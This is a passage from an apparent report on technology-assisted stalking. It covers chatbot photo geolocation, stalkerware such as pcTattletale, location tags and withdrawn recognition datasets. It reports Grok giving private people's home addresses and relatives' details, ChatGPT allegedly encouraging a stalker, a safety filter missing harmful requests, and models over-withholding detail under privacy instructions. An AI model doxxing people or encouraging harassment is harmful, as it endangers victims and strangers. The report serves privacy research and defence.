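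However, a stalker may have many photos of the same person. If each of five photos had a 17.4% chance of a close guess, the chance of at least one close guess would be 1 − 0.826⁵, or 62%. The real figure would be lower if all five showed the same featureless garden. The stalker also wouldn't know which guess was right unless he already knew roughly where the person lived.

Models also probably know California well. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, tested 13 models on 810 images from around the world. On the street-level task, scores were up to 42.7% higher for images from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, than for images from the Chinese site Bilibili. Web search improved street-level results by an average of 6.5% in relative terms but did not reliably help models name the country.

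### Newer models and expert players

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, in October and November 2026. On 4,536 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, Gemini placed 24.3% within a kilometer of where they were taken and 7.5% within 100 meters; the figures for GPT-6.1 Sol were 17.2% and 5.7%. These photos are different from the California set, so the scores don't show how much models have improved.

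On 5,000 street images, Gemini placed only 7.0% within a kilometer and the other model 6.1%. Both figures are probably too high, because Jiang and colleagues found that 274 of the images had GPS coordinates printed on them. If Gemini read the coordinates on all 274, it located only 74 of the other 4,726 images, or 1.6%. Photos that people take may be easier to locate than random stretches of road, which have few clues, because people often take photos in recognizable places.

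Jiang and colleagues also found that much of the apparent lead of specialized systems comes from matching a photo to others by the same photographer. These systems compare a new photo with a database of photos whose locations are known. One of them, GeoRanker, placed 25.1% of the Flickr photos within a kilometer when the database included other pictures by the same people. When the researchers removed those pictures and kept the database the same size, it placed 12.1%, half as many as Gemini. Someone who has posted years of geotagged photos may therefore be easier to find this way, though if she has moved, those photos would tend to point to her old town.

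Chatbots' median error in locating photographs varies so much between tests that a single figure means little. In *From Pixels to Places* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median error of 0.7 kilometers on one image set and 4.6 kilometers in California. *GeoAgent* (2026), which let models move through street scenes, reports median errors of 5 kilometers for Gemini 3.0 Flash, 688 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 996 for its human reference.

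Skilled people do far better than that human reference. Talreja and colleagues used 500 scenes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of street images. Three top players, including the 2025 world champion, named the right country 90% to 97% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 90.4% and GPT-5 88.4%. The comparison covers only countries, so it doesn't show whether players or models are better at finding a street. But almost anyone can use a chatbot, while few stalkers have help from a top player.

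### Grok and home addresses

A chatbot with web search can also find a person's home address from their name. For *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (December 2025), Harrison Dupré tested the free web version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for 10 of them, out-of-date addresses for another seven, and work addresses for four. In about a dozen cases, it returned details of other people, often with similar names. It refused outright only once.

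Grok also provided phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives that users had not requested. A former partner could use these to pressure a victim's relatives into saying where she is, which is already a common tactic.

The addresses were mostly available online already. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, treats the problem as part of the wider data broker trade. Harrison Dupré makes the same point but adds that people-search sites are crowded and hard to use, while Grok cross-checked them against social media and workplace pages in seconds. Grok's mistakes could also endanger strangers, because a wrong address given confidently could send a stalker to somebody else's home.

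This was a journalist's test, and none of the 33 people is known to have been stalked as a result. Days earlier, though, Grok had appeared to reveal the address of a well-known sports media founder when X users asked for it. Harrison Dupré then reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* that the chatbot also gave advice on following people. xAI did not respond to questions about the addresses. The tests are a year old, so Grok may behave differently today.

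### What the companies allow

xAI's terms already prohibited using Grok to violate a person's privacy. According to Harrison Dupré, its model card also said that filters would reject classes of harmful requests, but did not specifically list stalking or requests for personal information among them. The rule applied to users, and the chatbot did little to enforce it.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that its models should never provide detailed instructions for violating personal privacy. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells them to follow users' instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer, more limited answer. Whether answering "Where is this?" violates anyone's privacy depends on the photo and on who is asking.

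The table compares what the chatbots did in the two tests from 2025.

| Company | Photos answered with an address | Requests for a private person's home address |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78% (GPT-5), 13% (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT declined |
| Google | 85% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Gemini declined |
| Anthropic | 9% to 24% (Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) | Claude declined |
| xAI | not tested | Grok gave current addresses for 10 of 33 people |

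Three of the four chatbots refused to find an address from a name, but two of those three usually tried to find one from a photo. The first column is only a rough measure of refusals because it also excludes answers that were too vague or in the wrong format. Neither test involved naming a private person from their face, so the results don't show how often chatbots refuse to do that.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra generally responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to forbidden requests that combine text and images, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. One of its safeguards combines warning signs from several conversations, which may do more to prevent stalking than any single refusal. A man who asks where a photo was taken could be planning a holiday, but the request is more worrying if he has spent a week writing angrily about the woman in it. OpenAI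 tested this safeguard on conversations about self-harm and violence, so its effect on stalking is uncertain.

### Refusing too much and too little

A model that refuses to locate anything avoids every harmful answer, but it is no help to a tourist or to a journalist checking a war photo. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in four small open models. People had labeled each of the 243 test photos with the most detail a model should give: a continent or region of the world, a country or city, or a precise place.

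The table shows how often the answers gave too much or too little detail, first by default and then with an added instruction to protect privacy.

| Model | Too much, default | Too much, with instruction | Too little, default | Too little, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.0% | 18.1% | 37.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.6% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 40.7% | 23.9% | 20.6% | 40.7% |
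| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% | 17.4% | 40.8% | 45.0% |

With the instruction, all four models gave too much detail less often and too little detail more often. Llama had the largest drop in giving too much detail, but it wrongly withheld detail twice as often as before.

Chen and colleagues then tried to control the models from the inside. Their software reads a model's internal state before the model answers, predicts how much detail the photo warrants, and steers the model toward more or less detail as it writes. This reduced both kinds of mistake in three of the four models, but the answers still had the right level of detail only 54% to 59% of the time. Large commercial chatbots may do better.

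The method also takes into account only the photo, not the purpose of the request. It would let a model give the exact location of a famous fountain, which is usually harmless. But if a woman posts a picture of that fountain from her lunch break, a former partner could use the same answer to learn which part of the city she now works in.

Other defenses have weaknesses too. Luo and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, a filter meant to catch harmful requests, consistently rated the researchers' requests safe. Blurring telltale details in a photo gave limited protection because the models used the remaining clues.

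### A stalking case that mentions ChatGPT

The best-known stalking prosecution involving a chatbot had little to do with finding people. In December 2025, a federal grand jury indicted a 31-year-old man from Whitehall, near Pittsburgh, on 14 counts (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats*, 2025). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1506* (2026), he stalked, threatened or doxxed 11 women over about six months and pleaded guilty in March 2026.

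Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* reports that a man accused of stalking called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". According to the indictment, it encouraged him to continue his podcast, in which he attacked women, and to visit more gyms to meet them. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* makes clear that this account comes from the man himself. He had an obvious reason to shift some of the blame to ChatGPT, and his guilty plea doesn't prove that it said what he claimed.

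A rule against giving out addresses would not have prevented this kind of help. If his account is accurate, ChatGPT needed to detect from his messages that he was harassing women and stop encouraging him.

### How GeoSpy closed to the public

GeoSpy, a tool built to locate photos, instead restricted who could use it. According to Silverman's *AI-enabled geolocation* (2025), its founder, Daniel Heinen, first shared it on Reddit in about 2023 as a side project. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate* reported that members of the public had used it for months, and that some had asked for help stalking specific women. Heinen pushed back aggressively against these requests, but his company, Graylark Technologies, closed public access only after 404 Media contacted him. PetaPixel's *GeoSpy is an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* covered the change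 in January 2025.

These requests are some of the clearest evidence that would-be stalkers want photo geolocation, though the reports don't say that anyone used GeoSpy to find a woman. GeoSpy may be more precise than a chatbot. 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes 'GeoSpy', an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* says it can identify a specific building, in some cases from an indoor photo with no view of the street. Heinen, who sells GeoSpy, told Silverman that using a language model for this work was like doing surgery with a chainsaw instead of a scalpel. Jiang and colleagues did not include GeoSpy in their comparison.

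Police kept access to the tool after it closed to the public. The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles Police Department have bought it, according to 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying 'GeoSpy', an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds*. As with plate readers, these searches need independent audits, because an officer who can upload a crime scene photo can just as easily upload one from his ex-wife's social media account.

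### What refusals achieve when other services exist

If a chatbot refuses to give a stalker someone's home address, the stalker may be able to buy it from a data broker in a few minutes for a small fee. The refusal would probably deter an impulsive stranger more than a determined former partner. But it also does little harm to other users, because few people need a chatbot to find a private person's home. Grok's failure was therefore easy to avoid, and its three main competitors had avoided it.

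A chatbot's refusal to name a stranger protects that person less because users can turn to face search engines instead. The refusal still matters, because a chatbot that named private people would offer the same service free to far more users.

Refusals could do more against photo geolocation, since GeoSpy is no longer open to everyone and most people are bad at the task. Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download, placed only slightly more photos within 564 meters than the non-experts did. Yet GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused geolocation requests least often, and this is also the task where refusing every request would hurt legitimate users most. As a reasonable compromise, chatbots could name only the city when a photo shows an identifiable person or a private home, and give exact locations for landmarks and empty streets. That would frustrate some honest users, such as someone trying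 to place an old family portrait, but they could still ask for help from people who can judge their reasons.

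## Stalkerware and location tags

A stalker who can get hold of the victim's phone or bag for a minute has little need for photo geolocation or street cameras. Stalkerware on her phone shows him her messages and location, and a location tag in her bag or car shows him where she goes. Unlike a camera search, both leave something she may find.

### What stalkerware collects

Stalkerware can typically read text messages, view photos, track the phone's location, record calls and log what the victim types, according to *Stalkerware Test 2025*, a test of Android security apps by the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, working with EFF. Some products also record the screen. Encrypted messaging apps don't protect against this, because the victim has to display a message to read it.

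A stalker usually needs the victim's unlocked phone in his hands once, because most stalkerware can't be installed remotely. Installation can take less than a minute. The software then sends what it collects to a website where he logs in, so he doesn't need the phone again. The app usually removes its icon after installation, and some products can't be uninstalled without a password the stalker has set. A phone he gives the victim as a present may already contain the software, even if it is still in shrink-wrap.

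This requirement keeps out strangers but not most partners. *Brazilian Favela Women*, a 2021 paper on technology abuse, cites a survey by the nonprofit Instituto Avon in which 51% of participants said they shared their phone's PIN or password with their partner. Among Brazilian women aged 16 to 24, a partner had checked the email or social media of 32% without permission, and 15% had been forced to reveal their Facebook password.

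### Methods that need no spyware

Someone who knows their partner's password can often monitor them without installing anything. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) examines five online forums where people discussed monitoring a partner, three of them about infidelity. Their methods included getting into the partner's accounts, tricking the partner and using spyware. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) adds that abusers often have access to shared devices and accounts, and cites a survey of online retailers that found more than 2,000 different devices suitable for spying on a partner. Forums and shop listings show what is possible, but not how often abusers use each method.

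Abusers don't always need spyware, as Refuge's smartwatch example shows. Ordinary location apps can serve the same purpose. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) lists phone-finding apps among the tools of partner surveillance. A couple may share their locations so that each knows when the other will be home. If they separate and the woman forgets to turn sharing off, the app will show her ex-partner where she has moved. A security scan is unlikely to report this, because the app is working as intended.

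### Detection figures

The most regular figures on stalkerware come from Kaspersky, a Russian security company that counts how many users of its own products are affected. The table combines three of its publications: *The State of Stalkerware in 2019* (2020), its report for 2023, and *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don’t recognize it* (2026).

| Period | Affected users |
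|---|---|
| 2018 | 40,386 |
| 2019 | 67,500 |
| 2022 | 29,312 |
| 2023 | 31,031 |
| 2024 and 2025 together | more than 34,000 |

The last row works out at about 17,000 a year, a little over half the figure for 2023. The drop may mean that stalkerware has become less common, that Kaspersky is protecting fewer phones, or both. Kaspersky's Android app was not on Google Play when AV-Comparatives ran its test in September 2025.

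Kaspersky's figures leave out every phone without its software, every stalkerware app the software fails to recognize, and every stalker who logs in to a shared account. These omissions could be large. In 2019, about 3,800 of Kaspersky's affected users, or 5.6%, were in the United States. In that year's American survey, 394,000 victims said the stalker had tracked them with an electronic device or app, about 100 times as many. The survey figure also covers GPS trackers and phone-finding apps, so stalkerware explains only part of the difference.

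Some stalkers may have switched to location tags. EFF (2025) and the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *EFF and AV-Comparatives* (2025) both suggest that cheap Bluetooth trackers may be undercutting the stalkerware market. Both point out that AV-Comparatives tested 17 stalkerware products in 2025, compared with 20 in 2020 and 2021. That is weak evidence of a shrinking market, since the testers chose which popular products to include, and Kaspersky reports finding 33 previously unseen families of stalkerware.

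### pcTattletale and the undercover customer

American prosecutors have convicted very few people for selling stalkerware. The most recent is Bryan Fleming, who ran a Michigan company called pcTattletale. Its software recorded everything the victim did on a phone or computer as a video that the customer could watch online.

Fleming advertised it openly to suspicious partners. According to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*, he made a YouTube appearance in which he recommended it for a "spouse you're worried about" and promised that the person wouldn't be able to see it on their phone. The company's website warned customers not to use the product illegally, but also said it had helped thousands of spouses.

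Homeland Security Investigations, a federal law enforcement agency, began investigating pcTattletale and more than 100 other stalkerware websites in June 2021. That November, an agent contacted Fleming while posing as a marketer who wanted to earn commission. Fleming sent him banner advertisements, one of which called pcTattletale the "#1 catch a cheater spy app". Days later, the agent posed as a customer trying to install the app on a boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help.

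In January 2022, the agent installed the software on a test phone and confirmed that he could see its messages, browsing and location remotely. A subscription covering three devices cost $99.99. Investigators then got a warrant for Fleming's emails and found messages from several customers asking for help spying on partners. In 2019, one worried that the purchase would appear on a boyfriend's credit card statement. Fleming replied that it could appear as a "generic computer scan".

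### The breach and the sentence

Fleming was arrested in December 2022 and released the next day, according to heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court*, but pcTattletale kept operating until 2024 despite HSI's investigation.

Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026) reports that the company left victims' screenshots in an unprotected online database in 2021. In 2024, a researcher found that anyone could retrieve the latest screenshot from any monitored device. Another person broke into the company's systems, defaced its website and published its data. Victims whose partners had already read their messages now risked having strangers read them too. After the hack, Amazon, which hosted the service, locked the account, and Fleming abandoned the product and deleted what was on its servers.

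Nobody knows how many people used pcTattletale. The hacker counted 138,000 customers and more than 300 million stored screenshots. Fleming told the court he had gained about 1,200 customers a year, which would be about 7,000 over the six years covered by the charge. The hacker's count may include people who registered without paying.

In January 2026, Fleming pleaded guilty to one count of making, distributing, possessing and advertising interception devices. On April 3, a federal judge in San Diego fined him $5,000 and sentenced him to the one day he had already served in custody, according to Smalley in *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* reports that he also received supervised release. Sentencing guidelines had suggested up to six months in prison.

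The fine equals the price of 50 subscriptions, or about two weeks of sales if Fleming's own customer figure is right and everyone paid $99.99. He must also forfeit assets connected with the crime, which may cost him more than the fine.

No victim submitted a statement to the court about the effects of the crime, and heise online suggests that this may have contributed to the light sentence. Many victims may never have known that pcTattletale was on their phones. The court file doesn't show how hard the government tried to tell them.

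### The interception-device offense

Fleming's offense concerns the product itself. Under US federal law, it is a crime to make, sell or advertise a device knowing that its design makes it primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. Prosecutors don't have to show that the seller spied on anyone or identify a particular victim.

Prosecutors have to prove what the product is mainly for and what the seller knew. That is difficult when a company sells the same functions to parents or employers and tells customers to get permission first. AV-Comparatives considers such warnings largely meaningless, because the companies design the apps to stay hidden. Fleming made the case against him much easier to prove by advertising to jealous partners and answering their emails. This offense would not fit location tags well, since they don't intercept communications and most people buy them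 to find their keys.

Before Fleming, the last such conviction was in 2014, when the maker of an app called StealthGenie pleaded guilty. He paid a $500,000 fine and did not go to prison. Many sellers are outside the United States, where American police can't reach them. SC Media's *Spyware maker avoids jail time in landmark case* reports that HSI focused on Fleming because he was in the United States. Eva Galperin of EFF told The Record that she could count on one hand the companies that had faced consequences. She expects Fleming's plea to discourage other sellers in the United States. It may, but a $5,000 fine nearly five years after the investigation began is a weak deterrent.

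The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without a criminal conviction. In 2021, it banned the company behind the stalkerware app SpyFone and the company's chief executive from the surveillance business. It also ordered the company to delete the data it had collected illegally and notify the owners of the monitored phones. That notice may help victims more than a fine would, because it tells them that someone has been watching them. But the FTC also has difficulty acting against sellers abroad.

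### App-store bans and security scans

Google bans stalkerware from its Play store, but the ban mainly changes where customers get it. According to AV-Comparatives, most stalkerware now comes from developers' websites, often with instructions to turn off the phone's protections. Someone holding the victim's unlocked phone can usually turn these off.

Security apps can still find stalkerware after it is installed. AV-Comparatives put 17 popular stalkerware products, one at a time, on a Samsung phone running Android 15 and scanned the phone with 13 security apps.

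| Security app | Products detected, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Malwarebytes | 17 |
| Bitdefender, ESET, Kaspersky, McAfee | 16 each |
| Avast, Avira, F-Secure | 15 each |
| Norton, Sophos | 14 each |
| G Data | 11 |
| Trend Micro | 10 |
| Google Play Protect | 9 |

Play Protect's score, the lowest, matters most because it comes with most Android phones and may be the only protection for someone who suspects nothing. The result didn't surprise EFF, since some stalkerware comes with instructions for disabling Play Protect. Results can also change within a few years. G Data was the only app to detect every product in 2021, but it missed six four years later.

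If a victim deletes stalkerware, the stalker stops receiving data and may realize that she knows about it, which can put her in danger. Most of the detection apps recommended immediate removal, and only Kaspersky's included a warning about this danger. Many alerts read something like "Threat detected", with no indication that the threat is probably someone she knows. All the apps also showed their alerts on the monitored phone, where a stalker watching its screen could see them. An email to an account he can't read would be safer.

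### Whether UltraMob shows a gap

Apple reviews iPhone apps before listing them in its App Store, but a spyware app called MySupport recently got through. The Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno described it on November 30 in *UltraMob* (2026). MySupport was presented as a tool for checking mobile coverage. It appeared in the store at the end of March and received 11 updates by the end of September. According to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026), it had fewer than 5,000 downloads and is no longer available.

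MySupport began spying only after the user had entered a code and run a separate set of automated actions. An Apple reviewer without a code would probably have seen only a network tool. Once active, the app could access the phone's microphone, photos, videos and WhatsApp chats, according to *A spyware app was reportedly on the App Store for six months* (Holt, 2026).

UltraMob was probably not made for private stalkers. Osservatorio Nessuno links it to Robco, a previously unknown Italian surveillance company, and its operators seem to have given codes only to people they had chosen to target. EDRi's *Inside Italy's low-cost spyware economy* describes similar Italian products that work with help from internet providers, at the request of police or courts. None of the reports mentions a jealous partner using UltraMob.

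The gap still matters, because a stalker holding his partner's phone could enter a code himself. But a company selling such an app to the public would have to advertise what it does, and Apple could buy a code just as the HSI agent bought a pcTattletale subscription. App Store review is therefore better at stopping mass-market stalkerware than spyware aimed at a few selected targets.

### How location tags work

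A location tag, such as Apple's AirTag, is a coin-sized device that people attach to keys or luggage. It has no GPS receiver or internet connection. *Okay Google, Where's My Tracker?* (Böttger, Matern and colleagues, 2025) explains that it broadcasts a short Bluetooth signal instead. A participating phone that picks up the signal works out its own location and sends that to the network. The tag's owner then sees where the phone was.

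Strangers' phones report a tag's location without their owners noticing. Apple has said its network includes up to a billion devices, and Google's, launched in April 2024, can use most modern Android phones. Both networks encrypt the reports so that only the tag's owner can read them. This protects the owner if someone breaks into the network, but it doesn't protect a person carrying a tag that someone else has hidden.

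Tags are better at revealing a person's routine than at following them live. *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023) tested AirTags and Samsung's SmartTags and found that a stalker could retrace half of a person's movements to within 10 meters after a one-hour delay. Locating someone to within 100 meters usually took at least 10 minutes, by which time a person in a car could be several kilometers away. An hour's delay doesn't stop a stalker from learning where someone sleeps or works.

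To limit misuse, Google's network by default shows a tag's location only after several phones have reported it, and then only approximately. Android phones also discard sightings of other people's tags within 100 meters of the phone owner's home, so a victim's own phone shouldn't reveal her address, though a visitor's phone still could.

### How a phone notices an unknown tag

Apple and Google phones warn their users when somebody else's tag seems to be traveling with them. To do that, the phone has to recognize the same tag each time it picks up the signal, which conflicts with another privacy feature. A Google-compatible tag normally changes its Bluetooth address about every 17 minutes, because strangers could otherwise follow its owner by listening for a fixed address. But a tag that keeps changing its address looks like a series of different tags to a victim's phone.

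Google's solution is a separate mode in which the tag keeps the same address for 24 hours, long enough for a nearby phone to detect that the tag is following it. AirTags also chirp if they move after a long time away from their owner.

The two companies now also warn users about each other's tags. An iPhone can detect a tag paired with an Android phone, and vice versa, according to Tsai's *Unwanted Tracking Alerts in iOS and Android*. Tsai worries about false alarms, for example when someone walks with a friend who has a tag in a pocket. If a phone gave an alert for every tag in a train carriage, people would soon ignore the alerts, so it has to wait for stronger evidence.

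### Tests of the alerts

Gerhardt, Fassl and Krombholz (2024), in *Will our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?*, measured how long an alert takes to appear. They first checked that each phone's settings allowed alerts. They then gave AirTags to 50 colleagues, who knew about the test and kept the tags with them for two days or until an alert appeared.

| Phone | Received an alert | Median delay | Average delay |
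|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 25 of 25 | 4 hours | 4 hours 58 minutes |
| Android | 14 of 25 | 4 hours 30 minutes | 11 hours 51 minutes |

The Android delays cover only the 14 people who received an alert. The other 11 received none in two days, and the researchers found no pattern in the phones' age or software that explained why. The iPhone result was perfect, but the test was too small to rule out alerts failing on about one iPhone in ten.

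These results may be better than most people's, because many participants had settings that would have blocked the alerts. Some had turned off Bluetooth or location services for unrelated reasons. But the phones ran 2023 software, and Apple and Google may have improved the alerts since. Mishra, Noubir and colleagues (2026), in *AirCatch*, still describe protection against tags as uneven and sometimes slow in crowded places.

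Most alerts came after the person had arrived home. On iPhones this is deliberate, because a tag that follows someone all the way home is less likely to belong to another passenger. But the stalker may then learn the address before the victim learns about the tag. A former partner who used to live there already knows the address, but if a woman has just moved into a shelter, the alert may come too late to keep her location secret.

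### How people respond to an alert

A victim also has to understand the alert. In a second experiment, reported by Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues in *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection*, 19 people carried a disguised AirTag in what they thought was a study of activity tracking. Many ignored the alert completely.

The iPhone alert is titled "AirTag Found Moving With You" and says the owner can see the tag's location. Gerhardt and Fassl (2025) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking* that the alert never mentions stalking, so someone who doesn't know what an AirTag is may not see the danger. One participant said they would switch off their phone, which wouldn't help because other people's phones would keep reporting the tag.

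Participants also had to find an AirTag in the trunk of a car. Many struggled to hear its faint chirp, and some couldn't tell whether the sound came from the tag or from the phone in their hand. *Stop Following Me!* (Turk and Hutchings, 2024) likewise found problems with the availability, usability and effectiveness of trackers' anti-stalking features. Apple and Google could, with very little effort, show a clearer message, such as "Someone may be using this tag to follow you". It would alarm some people who had only borrowed a friend's keys, but they could easily find out whose tag it was.

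### Compared with a camera match

Stalkerware and location tags are more useful than any of the camera searches in the earlier sections to a stalker who can reach the victim or her belongings. A tag keeps reporting her location on streets, on buses and in other people's homes, as long as there are phones nearby. Stalkerware reveals what she writes, which cameras can rarely capture. Neither tool requires access to a camera network, and the stalker doesn't have to sort through pictures of strangers.

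The main weakness of stalkerware and location tags is that they require access. A man fixated on a stranger can't unlock her phone, and a former partner may lose his only source of information when she changes her phone and passwords. A face search or a camera network would add most for stalkers like these.

Stalkers are also more likely to be discovered if they use a tag or an app than if they use a camera. A security scan can find stalkerware, and a phone can find a tag. Police can then ask Apple which account an AirTag belongs to. A camera match leaves nothing on the victim's phone, clothes or car. In Georgia, mechanics found no tracker on a woman's car because her former boyfriend, a police chief, was using plate readers.

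## Open release of recognition code, models and datasets

A stalker who can't reach the victim's phone or bag could try running recognition software on his own computer. Researchers in person re-identification, gait recognition and lip reading have published much of what he would need, including trained models. Once he has downloaded a model, its developer can't see what he does with it or take it back. Some researchers have tried to withdraw datasets after criticism, most prominently at Duke University. The Duke footage was still in use in May 2026, about seven years later.

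### What anyone can download

Researchers can release the code for building a model, the weights it learned in training, and the footage they trained it on. The weights are the most useful to a stalker, who then doesn't need to collect footage or train a model.

Trained model weights are also easy to find. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists a lip-reading project that provides both code and trained models. The GaitFace team tested four gait models as their developers had released them. Re-ID researchers often publish their models.

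Footage usually comes with more conditions, as the table shows.

| Recordings | Main use | Terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | Re-ID | No commercial use | Withdrawn in 2019, but derived copies remain in use |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Face recognition | Non-commercial research only | Withdrawn in 2019, but copies and trained models remained available |
| BRIAR | Face, gait and body recognition | Heavily restricted access | Still in use |
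| LRS2 | Lip reading | Academic, non-commercial research | Still in use |
| LRS3 | Lip reading | Research, with limits on TED's videos | Official downloads gone by July 2026 |
| LRW-1000 | Lip reading | Signed, research-only agreement | Offered on application |

### The Duke campus footage

In 2014, researchers at Duke University in North Carolina recorded people walking past eight cameras on campus. They recorded more than 2,000 students and visitors, according to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers collect and use data, reports that the people recorded had not consented. The Duke researchers shared the footage openly with other researchers in the United States, Europe and China.

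An investigation by Harvey and LaPlace found that four Chinese companies, Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk, had tested person re-identification on Duke's footage or on datasets made from it. Two Chinese military academies had also used the footage. Duke took the dataset down after the investigation and a Financial Times report. Sources give different dates for the removal, ranging from April to June 2, 2019.

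The withdrawal of Duke's dataset left other researchers with little guidance. One of the dataset's creators apologized that June and acknowledged breaking the university ethics board's rules, according to *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021). But the explanation did not appear in official channels, and the dataset's website stopped working. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that the field has no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. In three of six prominent withdrawals, including Duke's, the creators gave no reason.

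### Use after the withdrawal

Peng and colleagues checked a 20% sample of the papers that cited DukeMTMC or datasets made from it to see which had used the data. Sampled papers published in 2020, after the withdrawal, had used it 73 times, which scales up to about 365 uses that year across all the papers. The true number may be higher, because the researchers didn't know about every derived dataset.

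A search found no copies of the original DukeMTMC video, so its withdrawal did have some effect. But two datasets containing images from it were still available. Researchers had already been using one derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, far more than the original. It contains cropped pictures of people, which is all that most re-identification research needs.

The May 2026 paper by Iqbal and colleagues uses DukeMTMC-ReID to train and test models. It describes this use as "strictly for academic research" but does not mention that Duke withdrew the footage. It cites a 2025 paper about a re-ID model for the dataset, so the citation doesn't lead directly to the dataset's creators. The paper also lists Duke scores for fourteen rival methods published between 2022 and 2025. Researchers who stopped using the dataset would lose that comparison, which may be one reason so many continue to use it.

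The use of withdrawn datasets is hard to count. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the names of withdrawn datasets and found no machine learning systems that used them. Peng and colleagues had found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on one of those datasets, MS-Celeb-1M. A search by name will miss a model whose description doesn't mention its training data.

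MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about 10 million images of 100,000 people. The people were supposed to be celebrities, but some were included who just had jobs that required them to be online. Microsoft withdrew the dataset in 2019, telling the press that "the research challenge is over". Peng and colleagues later found that 20 of the 21 repositories they checked were still available.

Withdrawing a dataset mainly protects the people in it. It does much less for a stalking victim, who probably isn't in the training footage. A model trained on footage of Duke students can be used to search for anyone, and it keeps working after the footage is withdrawn. Developers can also train on other footage or on computer-generated images. Iqbal and colleagues tested their model on PersonX, a collection of 273,456 computer-generated images. Such images avoid the problem of consent, but a stalker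 could use a model trained on them just as easily.

### An ethics review at NeurIPS

Conference organizers can refuse to publish work that uses a withdrawn dataset. In 2020, four reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, favored accepting a re-ID paper that included results on DukeMTMC. A separate ethics review then objected that the students filmed for the dataset had not consented, that many probably didn't know they were being filmed, and that they had little power to object to surveillance by their own university.

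The ethics panel recommended that no accepted NeurIPS paper use the Duke dataset. The conference conditionally accepted a paper that had used it, requiring the authors to remove all the Duke results, state that the dataset should no longer be used, and reproduce their findings on other data. The program chairs checked the final version before approving it.

The review clearly changed that paper, but its wider effect is uncertain. The conference described conditional acceptance as rare. In a blog post about their research, Peng and colleagues counted at least 135 papers that used Duke data after its withdrawal, many at the field's most prestigious conferences. Papers were still reporting Duke results years later. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers avoided the dataset because they expected an objection.

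The three conditions also covered only the data. The conference urged the authors to acknowledge that surveillance is the usual purpose of re-ID, but it did not ask them to limit the release of their method. Reviewers trying to reduce stalking would have to consider who could use the finished model and on whose cameras.

### LRS2 and LRS3

The two main English lip-reading datasets have different terms of use. LRS2, made from BBC programs, is available for academic, non-commercial research, according to *Pay Attention to CTC* and *MoME* (2025).

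The license terms for LRS3, a dataset made from TED talks, are easier to misread. Both papers give its license as Creative Commons BY-NC-ND, which bans commercial use and the sharing of altered versions. But *Lip Reading Sentences 3*, a page from KAIST, the South Korean university that distributed the dataset, says researchers can download it under a Creative Commons license that allows both. According to KAIST's full license text, the permissive license covers the dataset, but anyone using the TED videos in it must also follow the stricter one.

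By November 2025, KAIST's page said downloads were "temporarily unavailable", without giving a reason. In July 2026, the downloads were gone and the page no longer called this temporary, according to a notice on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Andrew Zisserman, one of the dataset's creators, had confirmed to other researchers that the dataset was no longer available.

Copies are still circulating, and researchers who already had the data have continued to use it. *Curriculum-Based Noise Adaptation for Phoneme-to-Text Reconstruction in Visual Speech Recognition* (September 2026) tests its system on LRS3 and still describes the dataset as publicly available. One newer alternative, *LRS-VoxMM* (2026), offers more varied recordings in the same format, so researchers can use them with their existing software.

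The end of official downloads therefore does little to stop someone from reading lips with a model that is already public. It is more of a problem for a new research group that wants to check published results but has no authorized copy.

### Four ways to release a model

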